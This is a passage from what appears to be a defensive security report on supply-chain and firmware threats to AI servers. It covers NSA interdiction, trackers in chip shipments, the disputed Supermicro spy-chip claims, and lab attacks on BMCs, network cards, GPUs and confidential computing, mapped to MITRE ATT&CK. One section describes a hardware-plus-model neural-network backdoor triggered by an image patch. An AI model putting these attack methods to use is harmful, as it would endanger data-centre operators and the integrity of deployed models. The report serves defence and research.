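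The internal newsletter identifies the units that did the work and describes a real operation and its result. Another leaked briefing, which The Intercept (2014) published, describes NSA employees doing clandestine fieldwork with the CIA, FBI and Pentagon, some of it as recently as 2012. The documents leave little doubt that interdiction took place, but they don't include a technical description of the implants. No outside laboratory has published an examination of an intercepted router, so defenders have no chip or firmware image to look for.

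### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

The NSA's documents are old and concern routers and ordinary servers. In August 2025, Reuters reported a more recent operation involving AI hardware. US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they suspected were going to China in breach of US export rules. Two people with direct knowledge of the operation told Reuters that it covered only selected shipments under investigation (Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025).

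Five other people in the AI server business also knew of the trackers, which they said were in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others were much smaller, according to Fortune (2025). Most were in the packaging, but Crouse (2025) notes in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that some were inside the servers. The five people did not know who had installed the trackers or where on the route. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used the trackers.

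This case shows that someone can reach a current AI server between the factory and the buyer, open the box and sometimes the server, and let the shipment continue. It doesn't show that anyone stole data. A tracker needs only a battery and a radio and works independently of the server, but a spying implant has to connect to a particular chip or bus, work with the server's firmware, and send information out without disrupting the machine. That takes months of engineering on the same model of server, and the Reuters report contains no evidence of such work.

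The authorities may also have had help that a foreign spy would lack. American investigators have used location trackers for decades and can ask a carrier or manufacturer to cooperate. Reuters' sources didn't know who had installed the devices, so the report doesn't show how hard it would be to reach a server without such help. At least five people outside the government knew about the devices, which suggests that hiding things in shipments doesn't always keep them secret.

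### The Supermicro dispute

#### The 2018 claim

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a unit of the Chinese military had used factories in China to add tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The reporters said that in 2015 testers in Canada had found one of the chips, not much bigger than a grain of rice, on servers made for Elemental, a video company that Amazon was about to buy. They wrote that the attack had affected almost 30 companies, including Apple, and that 17 anonymous people had confirmed the manipulation or other elements of the attack.

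The claimed chip was technically plausible. Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) suggested that it probably attacked the BMC. A small chip would only need to inject a little code at the right point, and the rest of the attack would use the BMC's own network connection. Hackaday also noted that added hardware leaves physical evidence, unlike most hacking.

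Apple and Amazon denied the story in unusually specific terms. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had not contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. It also said that one of its subsidiaries had about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not the 7,000 reported. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Apple had judged that incident to be an accident.

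The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial*. This is weaker than saying they had investigated and found nothing. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported that the NCSC also asked anyone with credible intelligence to come forward. Bloomberg stood by its story when Apple called for a retraction (Fortune, 2018).

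Five days after the first article, Bloomberg named a source who described a different implant. Yossi Appleboum, whose company Sepio Systems specialises in hardware security, said he had inspected a Supermicro server at a large American telecommunications company. According to his account in the Los Angeles Times' *Hacked Supermicro hardware is found in a U.S. telecom company's server* (2018), unusual network traffic led to a physical inspection, which revealed an implant built into the server's Ethernet connector. He gave Bloomberg documents and analysis but couldn't name the client because of a confidentiality agreement. His is the most direct account of a physical find in the dispute, but he sold services for finding such implants, and Bloomberg didn't publish enough for another expert to check his conclusion.

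#### The sample of motherboards

Supermicro hired an outside company to investigate. In December 2018, Liang, Weigand and Penumatcha (2018) told customers in *Testing Finds No Malicious Hardware on Supermicro Motherboards* that the company had examined a representative sample of motherboards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in the article, boards bought by the companies named in it, and newer boards. A source quoted in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the investigators as Nardello & Co. They also checked design files and software, and looked for unexpected signals leaving the boards.

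This is useful evidence against widespread tampering, but it can't rule out a few altered boards sent to chosen customers. The letter doesn't give the sample size. When Bloomberg later asked who had selected the boards, Supermicro didn't answer.

#### The 2021 report

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021, after interviewing more than 50 people. *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021) described three incidents, which should be considered separately because the evidence for them differs.

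The earliest allegation concerned firmware. Six former officials said that in 2010 the Pentagon found malicious BIOS code in thousands of Supermicro servers, and that the code was sending information about the Pentagon's unclassified networks to China. Part of the code was in start-up instructions that were hard to erase, and the rest was in unused space on the BIOS chip. Investigators reportedly found the same code in servers from different factories, which suggested that somebody had added it during design. The NSA told Bloomberg it could not confirm the incident, and nobody has published the code.

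The second incident is partly confirmed, but ATT&CK would classify it as a software supply-chain attack, not a hardware one. In 2014, Intel traced a breach to a download from Supermicro's update site. Intel confirmed that it had dealt with a problem in "non-Intel software" on two systems and had lost no data. According to people who had seen Intel's presentation, the malware came in the same ZIP file as the firmware, which was itself untouched.

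This time, Robertson and Riley had named sources for the added chips. Mike Janke, an investor, said that two security companies he advised had examined the altered boards for the FBI. Mukul Kumar, formerly of the chip designer Altera, said the FBI had warned him about an extra chip in 2015. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, had heard about one from a colleague. All three accounts were secondhand. The accounts of scale were also hard to reconcile, since agents told Kumar that thousands of servers were affected, while two former officials described small batches.

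The security researcher Matt Tait criticised the article for its "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and challenged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had (Fortune, 2021). Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said no customer or agency had ever told it about a malicious chip.

Robertson and Riley also mention a less famous allegation, made in a 2010 criminal trial. Lee Chieffalo, who had managed a US Marine network centre in Iraq, testified that Lenovo laptops sold to the military had an extra chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Three former officials supported his account. Lenovo said it had not known of the testimony and that the military had never raised a concern with the company. The public record is better in this case because Chieffalo testified under his own name, but again no one has published an examination of a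 laptop.

#### The missing chip

Nobody in this dispute has produced a chip, an altered board or a photograph of one for independent examination. Robertson and Riley acknowledged that no customer had confirmed finding a malicious chip on a Supermicro board. A secret investigation could explain why the FBI kept its evidence, and perhaps why agencies chose their words carefully. Apple's denial is harder to explain this way, because the 2018 article claimed Apple had found the chips itself, and Apple said that nothing prevented it from speaking.

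Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack plausible but didn't believe the report. He argued that a photograph would have appeared by then if somebody had planted chips in large numbers, and that spies have easier and less obvious ways to get into network equipment. The lack of a photograph is strong evidence against an attack on almost 30 companies, but it would be weak evidence against tampering with a single server, which the customer might never open.

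### AI hardware in 2026

News reports from 2026 describe many cases of criminals reaching data-centre equipment in transit, though to steal it rather than alter it. Thieves took more than $100 million of equipment from June onwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. Some broke into freight brokers' online accounts to read cargo lists and delivery schedules, and in one case they apparently broadcast false GPS positions to hide a trailer's movements. The same information would help someone planning an interdiction, and nobody would report the shipment missing because it would still arrive.

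A buyer who checks a delivery by reading its serial-number labels can be deceived, because labels can be moved from one machine to another. In March 2026, American prosecutors accused three people linked to Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reported that they allegedly kept thousands of empty server cases in a warehouse to deceive inspectors, and that camera images showed workers using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies. The charges concern export controls and do not support Bloomberg's claims about spy chips.

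Manufacturers' records can help trace a machine after something has gone wrong. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, matched serial numbers from a Shanghai data centre to servers it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the servers had got to China, and its records didn't show what had happened to them after shipping.

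The reports of tampered AI hardware come from laboratories. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes how researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. They changed at most three of the model's neurons so that a trigger in an image, such as a small coloured square, produced unusually high values. Two tiny circuits in the chip detected those values and forced the wrong answer. The simplest version misclassified every triggered image in four datasets. Without the malicious chip, the altered model misclassified less than 1% of them, so two tools for finding tampered models detected nothing.

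The attacker must control both the model and the chip's design or manufacture, and the researchers were considering specialised chips in phones and cars rather than data-centre GPUs. The attack changes a model's answers without stealing its weights. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a different attack, starting from a DPU or a management controller, on an NVIDIA platform (Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Neither team reported a victim.

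### Which cases MITRE could list

The table compares each case with MITRE's rules for procedure examples, which require a named group, piece of software or campaign and exclude leaked material.

| Case | For listing it | Against listing it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA interdiction | Named agency and target, with the steps and the result | Leaked classified documents; no published implant |
| NSA server implants | Named agency; DEITYBOUNCE marked as deployed | The same leak rule; no named target |
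| Trackers in AI servers | Recent, with several sources and named manufacturers | No named agency and no sign of spying on data |
| Supermicro chips | Matches the entry's description; some named sources | Second-hand accounts, firm denials and no chip |
| Implant in an Ethernet connector | A named expert says he inspected it | Unnamed victim; no published analysis |
| Lenovo laptops in Iraq | Public testimony by a named witness | No named group and no technical report |

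None of these cases would qualify. The trackers also don't meet the definition of MITRE's *Compromise Hardware Supply Chain* technique, in which the attacker manipulates a product "for the purpose of data or system compromise". A device that only reports its location compromises neither data nor a system.

The NSA's interdiction programme is different because MITRE would object to the source of the evidence rather than its quality. MITRE already lists Equation's ability to rewrite hard-drive firmware, which Kaspersky discovered independently. If an outside laboratory found an interdiction implant and published its analysis, MITRE could list that too without relying on the leak. Until then, MITRE could note in the entry that public reports of interdiction exist but do not meet its rules for examples.

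The case against listing Supermicro is much stronger. Listing it would present a disputed claim as an established use of the technique, and defenders would spend time looking for a chip that nobody has shown them. At most, the reports count as what MITRE calls underreported evidence, which can support including the technique but not naming a culprit.

### How much an absence of reports can show

If attackers tampered with equipment in 20 separate operations, each with a 5% chance of discovery, and each discovery had a 30% chance of becoming public, the expected number of public cases would be 0.3. This invented example illustrates how little the public record might reveal.

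The chance that any one operation becomes public is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. Across 20 operations, the expected number of public reports is 0.3. The chance of no reports at all is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%. If better inspection raises the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected number rises to 3, and the chance of no reports falls to 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. (A common approximation, e⁻³, gives 5%.)

| | Poor inspection | Good inspection |
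|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovering each operation | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of publication after discovery | 30% | 30% |
| Expected public reports from 20 operations | 0.3 | 3 |
| Chance of no public reports | 74% | 4% |

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there have been 20 operations or none. After hearing of no cases, they should put the chance of 20 operations at about 42% if inspection is poor, or about 4% if it is good. Hearing of no cases is therefore informative only where people inspect well and publish what they find. If discovery stayed at 50% but only 3% of discoveries became public, the chance of hearing of no cases despite 20 operations would go back up to 74%.

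The calculation treats the operations as independent. If attackers used the same implant each time, buyers would tend to miss all of them or find several after one buyer published a photograph. For the same average number of reports, this would make it more likely that there were none, so the calculation may understate that chance.

The NSA's programme shows how this can happen. Its staff considered interdiction some of their most productive work in 2010, but the public learned about it from leaks, not from a customer who had opened a router. If Bloomberg's claim of almost 30 affected companies were true, far more people would have had a chance to find and photograph a chip, so the lack of such evidence counts more heavily against it. For GPU servers, the lack of a published case means little unless we know how many machines buyers open and whether they have a trusted board to compare them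 with.

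## Laboratory attacks on management controllers, network cards and GPUs

iLOBleed is the only attack described so far in which somebody put malicious firmware on a server's BMC. Researchers have found several other ways to take over a BMC, and have attacked most of the other important parts of a GPU server too. Their experiments show what an attacker can do with a given kind of access, such as a route to the management network, an account on the server or a few minutes with the case open. One of the flaws they reported, in AMI's BMC firmware, has since turned up in real attacks.

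### Management controllers

#### The AMI login bypass

Many server makers license MegaRAC, a BMC firmware product, from the American company AMI, adapt it and give it their own version numbers. A flaw in MegaRAC can affect more than a dozen manufacturers at once.

The security company Eclypsium found such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC's implementation of Redfish, the web interface through which administrators and their software manage servers. MegaRAC can accept requests from the server's own operating system without a password. It identified the source of a request partly from a value that the sender supplied, so an outsider could pose as the operating system and create an administrator account. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670, a server that holds eight NVIDIA GPUs.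 The researchers used an emulator for an Asus server and only read the code for an ASRock Rack device.

The attacker needs a network path to Redfish, or access to the host's internal connection to the BMC. Eclypsium rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 if Redfish is open to the internet, and 9.6 if the attacker must already be on the management network. A search found about 1,000 exposed controllers.

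AMI, HPE and Lenovo issued patches, but installing them requires taking servers offline. Finding the affected servers is also hard, because each manufacturer renumbers the firmware. Vlad Babkin, who discovered the flaw, said in Eclypsium's *BTS #54* (2025) that the only precise test is to try the attack, and that some old servers will probably never get a patch.

Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw when it published its report. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, "based on evidence of active exploitation". NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for American federal agencies to act. Eclypsium searched the list and found no earlier BMC flaw. But Moore (2026), in the Black Hat conference talk *Lights Out*, dates attackers' use of an HPE controller flaw to 2017 and 2018, years before CISA's listing.

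The public record doesn't show who the attackers were, whose servers they entered or what they did next. One of Eclypsium's podcast hosts asked a language model for likely culprits and got the names of several Chinese groups. The host presented this as speculation and said the company had no evidence pointing to any group or country.

Babkin offered two explanations for why BMC attacks had taken so long to appear on the list, and they could both be true. Large operators usually keep their BMCs on a separate network that attackers struggle to reach, and earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

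#### NVIDIA's tests

NVIDIA's offensive research team also attacked this firmware, MegaRAC. The team extracted a copy from a device and, without the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. According to DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023), the team first presented the work in August 2023, after examining one of NVIDIA's own products.

One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC during a login attempt, without a valid password. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* adds that the exploit wasn't difficult to write because the firmware lacked protections long standard on PCs, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. The BMC also encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys alongside them.

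The researchers then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the host's boot settings and get a command line on its operating system without any of the host's passwords. Secure Boot was off on that host. In a separate test, they turned Secure Boot off by writing to the host's firmware flash chip from the BMC.

AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices so that its customers could act sooner. One notice, NIST's *CVE-2023-25505 Detail*, concerns a flaw in the BMC of the DGX-1, an early NVIDIA GPU server. An attacker must already have some authorisation on the BMC to exploit it.

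#### Supermicro's signature checks

A BMC's signature check should stop someone with a stolen password from installing altered firmware. In Supermicro's BMCs, this check has failed repeatedly.

Supermicro patched a flaw in the BMC's firmware check in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the security company Binarly bypassed the patch (CVE-2025-7937) and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). Each firmware image contains a table that the BMC uses to check the rest of the image. As The Hacker News (2025) explains, a crafted image could direct the BMC to a fake table in an area that the signature didn't cover. The BMC would then accept altered firmware as genuine.

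The fix for CVE-2025-6198 was also incomplete. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes another flaw it left, which an attacker could use to trick an administrator into installing a malicious image. Ivanov (2026) hopes that *Have you patched?*, the third post in the series, will be the last.

The two 2025 flaws have only medium severity scores, 6.6 and 6.4, because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to exploit them. They are valuable to an attacker who has that access, because they allow a lasting implant. CISA's assessors recorded no exploitation of either flaw (MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2025; GCVE, 2025). However, they assessed CVE-2025-7937 within days of its publication, so that assessment is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

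These flaws and the AMI login bypass are in different companies' firmware, so an attacker couldn't simply combine them. The attacker would need another way into a Supermicro BMC, and research published in 2026 found several.

#### Password guessing and the 2026 flaws

IPMI, an older management protocol that most BMCs still support, has a design weakness in its login process. The BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password before the other side has proved that it knows the password. An attacker can save this value and test guesses against it on their own computer, so the BMC records no failed logins. Researchers published the problem in 2013. Manufacturers can't fix it without departing from the standard, though some let owners switch IPMI off.

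Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers that answered from the public internet, of which 24,650 gave out a password hash before login. About a third of the hashes came from passwords in public lists or in a predictable factory format. Supermicro's factory passwords, for example, are ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour.

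Lava's researchers tried this on two servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines and allows such testing. Both servers still had passwords in the factory format. The researchers stopped once they had recovered the passwords, and the rental company closed the exposure. Supermicro said it would consider longer passwords. At the same speed, a twelve-letter password would take about four weeks to recover, and a sixteen-letter one roughly 35,000 years.

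HD Moore, co-founder of the network-security company runZero, looked for new flaws in the login process. In his Black Hat talk, he reported 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical, across 31 vendors. Most require a valid login, but four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, give administrator access without one. One of these bypasses came from a feature that Supermicro had added to stop password values leaking.

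Moore also scanned 130,448 management devices inside companies' networks. An attacker who could reach them could have entered 8.3% without a password before his research, and 29.2% with the new flaws. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* gives somewhat higher figures, about 12% and one in three, from his talk at another conference. The sample came from runZero's customers, so the rate at an AI company could be quite different.

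Network World reports that the flaws were largely unpatched in August 2026 and mentions devices with a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password. runZero lists products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI among those affected, along with OpenBMC, a free BMC system that several manufacturers have adopted. TechSpot adds NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC. *Lights Out*, a runZero blog post (todb, 2026), disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws in September.

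#### Cloudborne

Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers, called bare-metal servers, then pass them to another customer. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) points out that one machine could have dozens of temporary owners, each with direct control of its hardware.

Eclypsium tested whether changes to a server's BMC would persist between customers at IBM's SoftLayer service, where some servers had Supermicro BMCs with known flaws. In the plan quoted by The Register, the researchers would rent a server, make a small change, return it and rent the same machine from another account. They changed one harmless bit in the BMC's firmware and added a BMC user. When they got the server back, IBM's cleaning process had removed the user but not the firmware change. They called the weakness Cloudborne.

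IBM rated the problem as low severity and said it would rewrite the BMC firmware between customers. Tech Monitor reports that on 26 February 2019 Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to IBM hardware, despite the reported rewriting. The researchers planted nothing malicious and never accessed another customer's data, so the experiment tested only the cleaning process. Eclypsium presented IBM as a case study of a wider problem in cloud services, though it had tested only one provider.

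### What control of a BMC gives an attacker

A BMC login gives an attacker nearly the same access as standing in front of the server with a keyboard and a USB stick. Whether the attacker can do more than that depends on the model.

| Level of control | What the attacker can do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator login | Use the server's screen, keyboard and power switch; choose what it boots; change BIOS settings | A running operating system still asks for its own password; a restart is visible |
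| Running programs on the BMC | Read stored passwords; falsify logs and sensor readings; try to attack other BMCs | Usually needs a further flaw |
| Altered BMC firmware | Stay after the owner reinstalls Linux or replaces the drives | Signature checks, where they work |
| Direct access to host memory | Read or change data while the server runs | The BMC chip's settings, the host's IOMMU, and sometimes a restart |

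The AMI bypass gives an attacker the first of these levels. Eclypsium's staff stress that the bypass alone doesn't provide a command line on the small Linux computer inside the BMC, though an attacker might enable one in the settings or gain it using one of NVIDIA's findings.

Network World describes some of Moore's attacks as ending with code running on the host. Moore is more cautious in his slides, which show that attackers can combine flaws to become an administrator on the BMC, but describe altering its firmware as "tough" and moving from the BMC to the host as harder still. The two accounts are compatible if an attacker is willing to restart the server, because booting a different disk image is a normal BMC feature and requires no flaw.

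However, a restart has drawbacks for an attacker because it interrupts whatever the GPUs are doing, clears the model from their memory, and gives the operator a reason to investigate. If the drives are encrypted, the attacker's disk image can't read them without the key. The NVIDIA team found an unencrypted disk, which made its job easier. A password on the firmware settings would have stopped the team from turning off Secure Boot through the settings menu, but wouldn't have stopped it from doing so by writing to the flash chip.

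Reading memory without being noticed is more difficult. HPE's older iLO 4 controller can already read and write a 16-megabyte window of the host's memory, and in 2019 researchers used that access to recover encryption keys from a server locked by the NotPetya malware. On Supermicro boards with newer BMC chips, Moore found that an attacker would first have to change protective settings and restart the host, and the host's IOMMU could still block the attempt. He considered the latest generation of these chips even harder to use this way. None of the demonstrations described here copied a model from GPU memory through a BMC.

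An attacker can also move from the host to the BMC. Many BMCs accept commands from an administrator on the host without a BMC password, so an intruder with root access to Linux could take over the BMC and then reach the management network. Some bare-metal cloud companies disable this host-to-BMC channel for that reason.

Moore describes another way to attack a BMC, through the bus it uses to query network cards, power supplies and GPUs for information about themselves. The BMC doesn't verify which device is replying, and it can mishandle a reply with false lengths. A counterfeit part, or a network card with altered firmware, could therefore attack the BMC from inside the case. A buyer who inspected only the BMC on delivery would miss the malicious part.

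### Network cards

#### Altered firmware

In 2010, Guillaume Delugré reverse-engineered the firmware of a common Broadcom network card and replaced it with his own, using only free tools. The card didn't check for a signature, but he needed administrator rights on the computer to install the firmware. Once installed, it could use direct memory access to reach the computer's memory.

That same year, Loïc Duflot and Yves-Alexis Perez of ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, took over a Broadcom network card remotely. Their talk, *Can you still trust your network card?* (2010), described a flaw in the card's remote-management feature that let specially made packets run code on the card's processor. From there, the researchers reached the host's memory and took control of the operating system. The feature was off by default, and Broadcom issued a fix.

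In 2011, Duflot, Perez and a colleague built a detector called NAVIS, which ran on the host and watched the card's processor for unusual behaviour. Detection was possible only because that model of card let the host see much of its internal state, and the same program wouldn't work on a different card.

NVIDIA's current ConnectX and BlueField cards normally accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Delugré's method would fail on them unless the attacker could also exploit a flaw in the signature check or had a stolen signing key. Supermicro's signature checks have had such flaws, but that is not evidence of how secure NVIDIA's are.

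#### Thunderclap and the IOMMU

The IOMMU is supposed to limit the damage a malicious card can do. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a programmable circuit board that behaved like an Intel network card. Operating systems loaded their normal driver and shared memory with the board as they would with a genuine card. The researchers could attach the board to a PCIe slot or to a Thunderbolt port, the fast external connector on many laptops.

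Most versions of Windows at the time didn't use the IOMMU against such devices, and Linux distributions commonly left it off. macOS turned it on by default, but that didn't stop the attack. The IOMMU grants access in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and a network packet may fill only part of one. The rest of the page can contain other data, including addresses that the operating system uses to decide which code to run next. The malicious card could take control of the computer by altering such data. On Linux, it could also bypass the IOMMU by marking its requests as already approved.

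Apple, Microsoft and Intel made changes after the researchers contacted them. Much of this work protected external ports, because a laptop owner may plug in a stranger's charger or projector. Linux generally treats a card inside a server as trusted.

On GPU servers, direct transfers between a network card and a GPU can also bypass the IOMMU, which is in the main processor. According to NVIDIA's documentation for NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, routing these transfers through the processor can slow them badly. The documentation includes instructions for turning off this routing on bare-metal servers. With the routing off, the IOMMU may still protect Linux from a malicious card but wouldn't check the card's requests to GPU memory.

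Thunderclap showed what a network card could do once it was malicious. It didn't involve GPUs or altering the firmware of a real network card. Duflot and Delugré had already shown how a card might become malicious, on hardware that is now more than fifteen years old.

#### DPUs and fast network protocols

A DPU runs its own operating system, so it gives researchers more to attack than an ordinary network card does. Eclypsium's October 2026 attack could start from a DPU, and Moore traced how far an attacker could get in seven products, including NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU.

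*SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated attacks in which one customer's program on a shared DPU read or changed another customer's data. The attacks were on cards from other manufacturers, and the paper proposed a new hardware design to prevent them. The risk is lower for an AI company that runs only its own software on a card than for a cloud provider.

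In *ReDMArk* (2021), Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues examined RDMA, which lets one server's network card read another server's memory without involving the second server's processor. Training clusters depend on RDMA. Each readable region of memory has a number that acts like a password, and on several cards the researchers could predict the next number from earlier ones. An attacker who could send packets on the cluster's network could then read or write memory without permission. The researchers recommended making these numbers random and encrypting connections. The attack doesn't change the card's firmware, so checking the firmware's hash would not detect it.

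### GPUs and memory

#### Firmware signing

NVIDIA began requiring signatures on some GPU firmware in 2014. Since the H100, its data-centre GPUs have also checked their firmware using a root of trust in the chip, and they can produce a signed report of what they loaded. The GPU attacks below target data in memory or the reports about the firmware, and none of them replaces the firmware itself.

A signature check also depends on the key's owner keeping it secret. In 2022, thieves stole files from NVIDIA that included two expired certificates for signing Windows drivers, and criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look legitimate. These were not firmware keys, but a thief who got the firmware key for a GPU model could sign an implant that every GPU of that model would accept.

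#### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. A program that reads the same rows of memory over and over can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, changing bits that it is not allowed to access. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory since 2014.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer also works on a GPU, producing eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. A single well-placed flip changed one weight in an image-recognition model enough to cut the model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The attacker must be able to run their own program on the same GPU as the victim, as customers of some cloud services can.

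NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, which stores extra bits so that the memory can correct single errors. On the A6000, ECC slowed the tested models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The researchers found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. The GPUs in a DGX B300 have ECC and memory closer to the A100's, so the A6000 result can't be assumed to apply to them.

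In 2026 the Toronto group went further with *GPUBreach*, which used bit flips to change the tables that control each program's access to GPU memory. This gave one program access to the rest of the GPU's memory. The attack then exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain administrator access to the host. The IOMMU was switched on but didn't prevent this, because the GPU wrote only to memory that the driver had legitimately shared with it. This experiment also used a workstation card.

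#### Devices on the memory bus

Confidential computing is meant to stop a server's owner from reading the data of a customer who rents the server. The main processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine and produces an attestation report, which the customer checks before sending anything secret. This protection can extend to NVIDIA's recent GPUs.

Three research projects defeated these protections in 2025 by putting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

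*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, describes a device that cost about $50 to build. It behaved normally while the server started and checked its memory, then redirected some of the processor's requests to different addresses. This exposed data protected by Intel's SGX and broke the guarantees of AMD's SEV-SNP. The device worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues only recorded the traffic between processor and memory. The data was encrypted, but the same value at the same address always produced the same encrypted result. By watching for repeats, the researchers worked out the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. Anyone with that key could make an unprotected computer appear to be protected. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000.

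*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, did the same with DDR5, the memory in current servers, for a similar price. The researchers took attestation keys from machines with Intel's newer TDX protection. They also showed that forged reports could make a customer's checks of NVIDIA's confidential computing pass while their AI workload ran unprotected.

All three attacks require someone to open the server and control its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products stop physical attacks of this kind, and neither offered a patch. A fix would probably require a different way of encrypting memory, and therefore new processors. The GPU's own memory is inside the same package as the chip, where interposers like the ones used in these attacks wouldn't fit.

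This matters less to a company that runs its models on its own premises with its own staff than to one that rents servers and relies on attestation to keep the provider from accessing its workloads, because the provider's technicians can open the servers at any time.

### What the experiments cost

The $50 figure for the interposer covers only the parts. It excludes the researchers' salaries, the boards that didn't work and the years they had already spent studying encrypted memory. It also excludes any cost of getting into a building, because the researchers used their own server.

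Moore's project shows more fully how much work is involved. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used several AI models to help analyse them. In one month the models processed 38 billion tokens, the units in which they read and write text, though he used half of them to measure how many devices were exposed. His notes record 396 failed experiments. He tested the remaining leads on nine physical servers, where he could crash a BMC as often as necessary, while an attacker inside a real data centre may get only one attempt before somebody notices.

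Moore has worked on BMC security since 2013, and an attacker who follows him doesn't have to repeat the work. Defenders did almost all the research behind the AMI bypass, which takes so little effort to use that, according to Eclypsium's Wes Dobry, attacking a thousand BMCs is no harder than attacking one. Eclypsium published the bypass in March 2025, and CISA had evidence of its use by June.

The remaining obstacles vary with the target. The largest for an outsider may be reaching the management network. A data centre employee already has that access and might need only an hour to work on an open server without being questioned. Researchers cannot measure either obstacle in a laboratory, because they start with the access they want to study.

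If a BMC still has its factory password, an attacker doesn't need to defeat a signature check, and the more elaborate attack will stay in the laboratory whatever it costs. Most of the companies that do this research sell firmware security, which gives them a reason to choose dramatic examples. Their technical results can still be correct, and AMI, Supermicro and Broadcom all issued fixes for what the researchers found.

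### The closest ATT&CK entries

Several of these attacks don't fit well under any of the hardware and firmware entries. The login bypass exploits a network service, which MITRE covers under a general technique, Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210). The GPU attacks fit best under techniques for changing data in memory or gaining higher privileges through a flaw. The last column is based on a defender who collects every log that the hardware and firmware analytics require. For the general techniques, it is based on the usual host and network logs.

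| Demonstration | Access needed | Closest ATT&CK entry | Could an analytic see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI login bypass | Network path to the BMC, or the host's internal connection to it | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Not from the host's logs; records of management traffic might help |
| NVIDIA's move from BMC to host flash | Control of the BMC | System Firmware (T1542.001) | No, because no flashing tool runs on the host |
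| Supermicro signature flaws | BMC administrator, or a deceived one | Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Only if the attacker installs the image from the host |
| IPMI password guessing | Network path to the BMC | Password Cracking (T1110.002) | No; the guessing happens on the attacker's computer |
| Moore's login bypasses | Network path to the BMC | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | As for the AMI bypass |
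| Cloudborne | A rented server | Component Firmware (T1542.002) | No for the next customer, who has no earlier baseline |
| Malicious part on the BMC's bus | A part altered before delivery or installed later | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | No, unless the part looks wrong in the inventory |
| Delugré's card firmware | Administrator on the host | Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Possibly, through the kernel's audit log |
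| Duflot and Perez's card takeover | Network path to the card | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | No; the code runs on the card |
| Thunderclap | A free port or slot | Hardware Additions (T1200) | It might see the device arrive, but not its memory requests |
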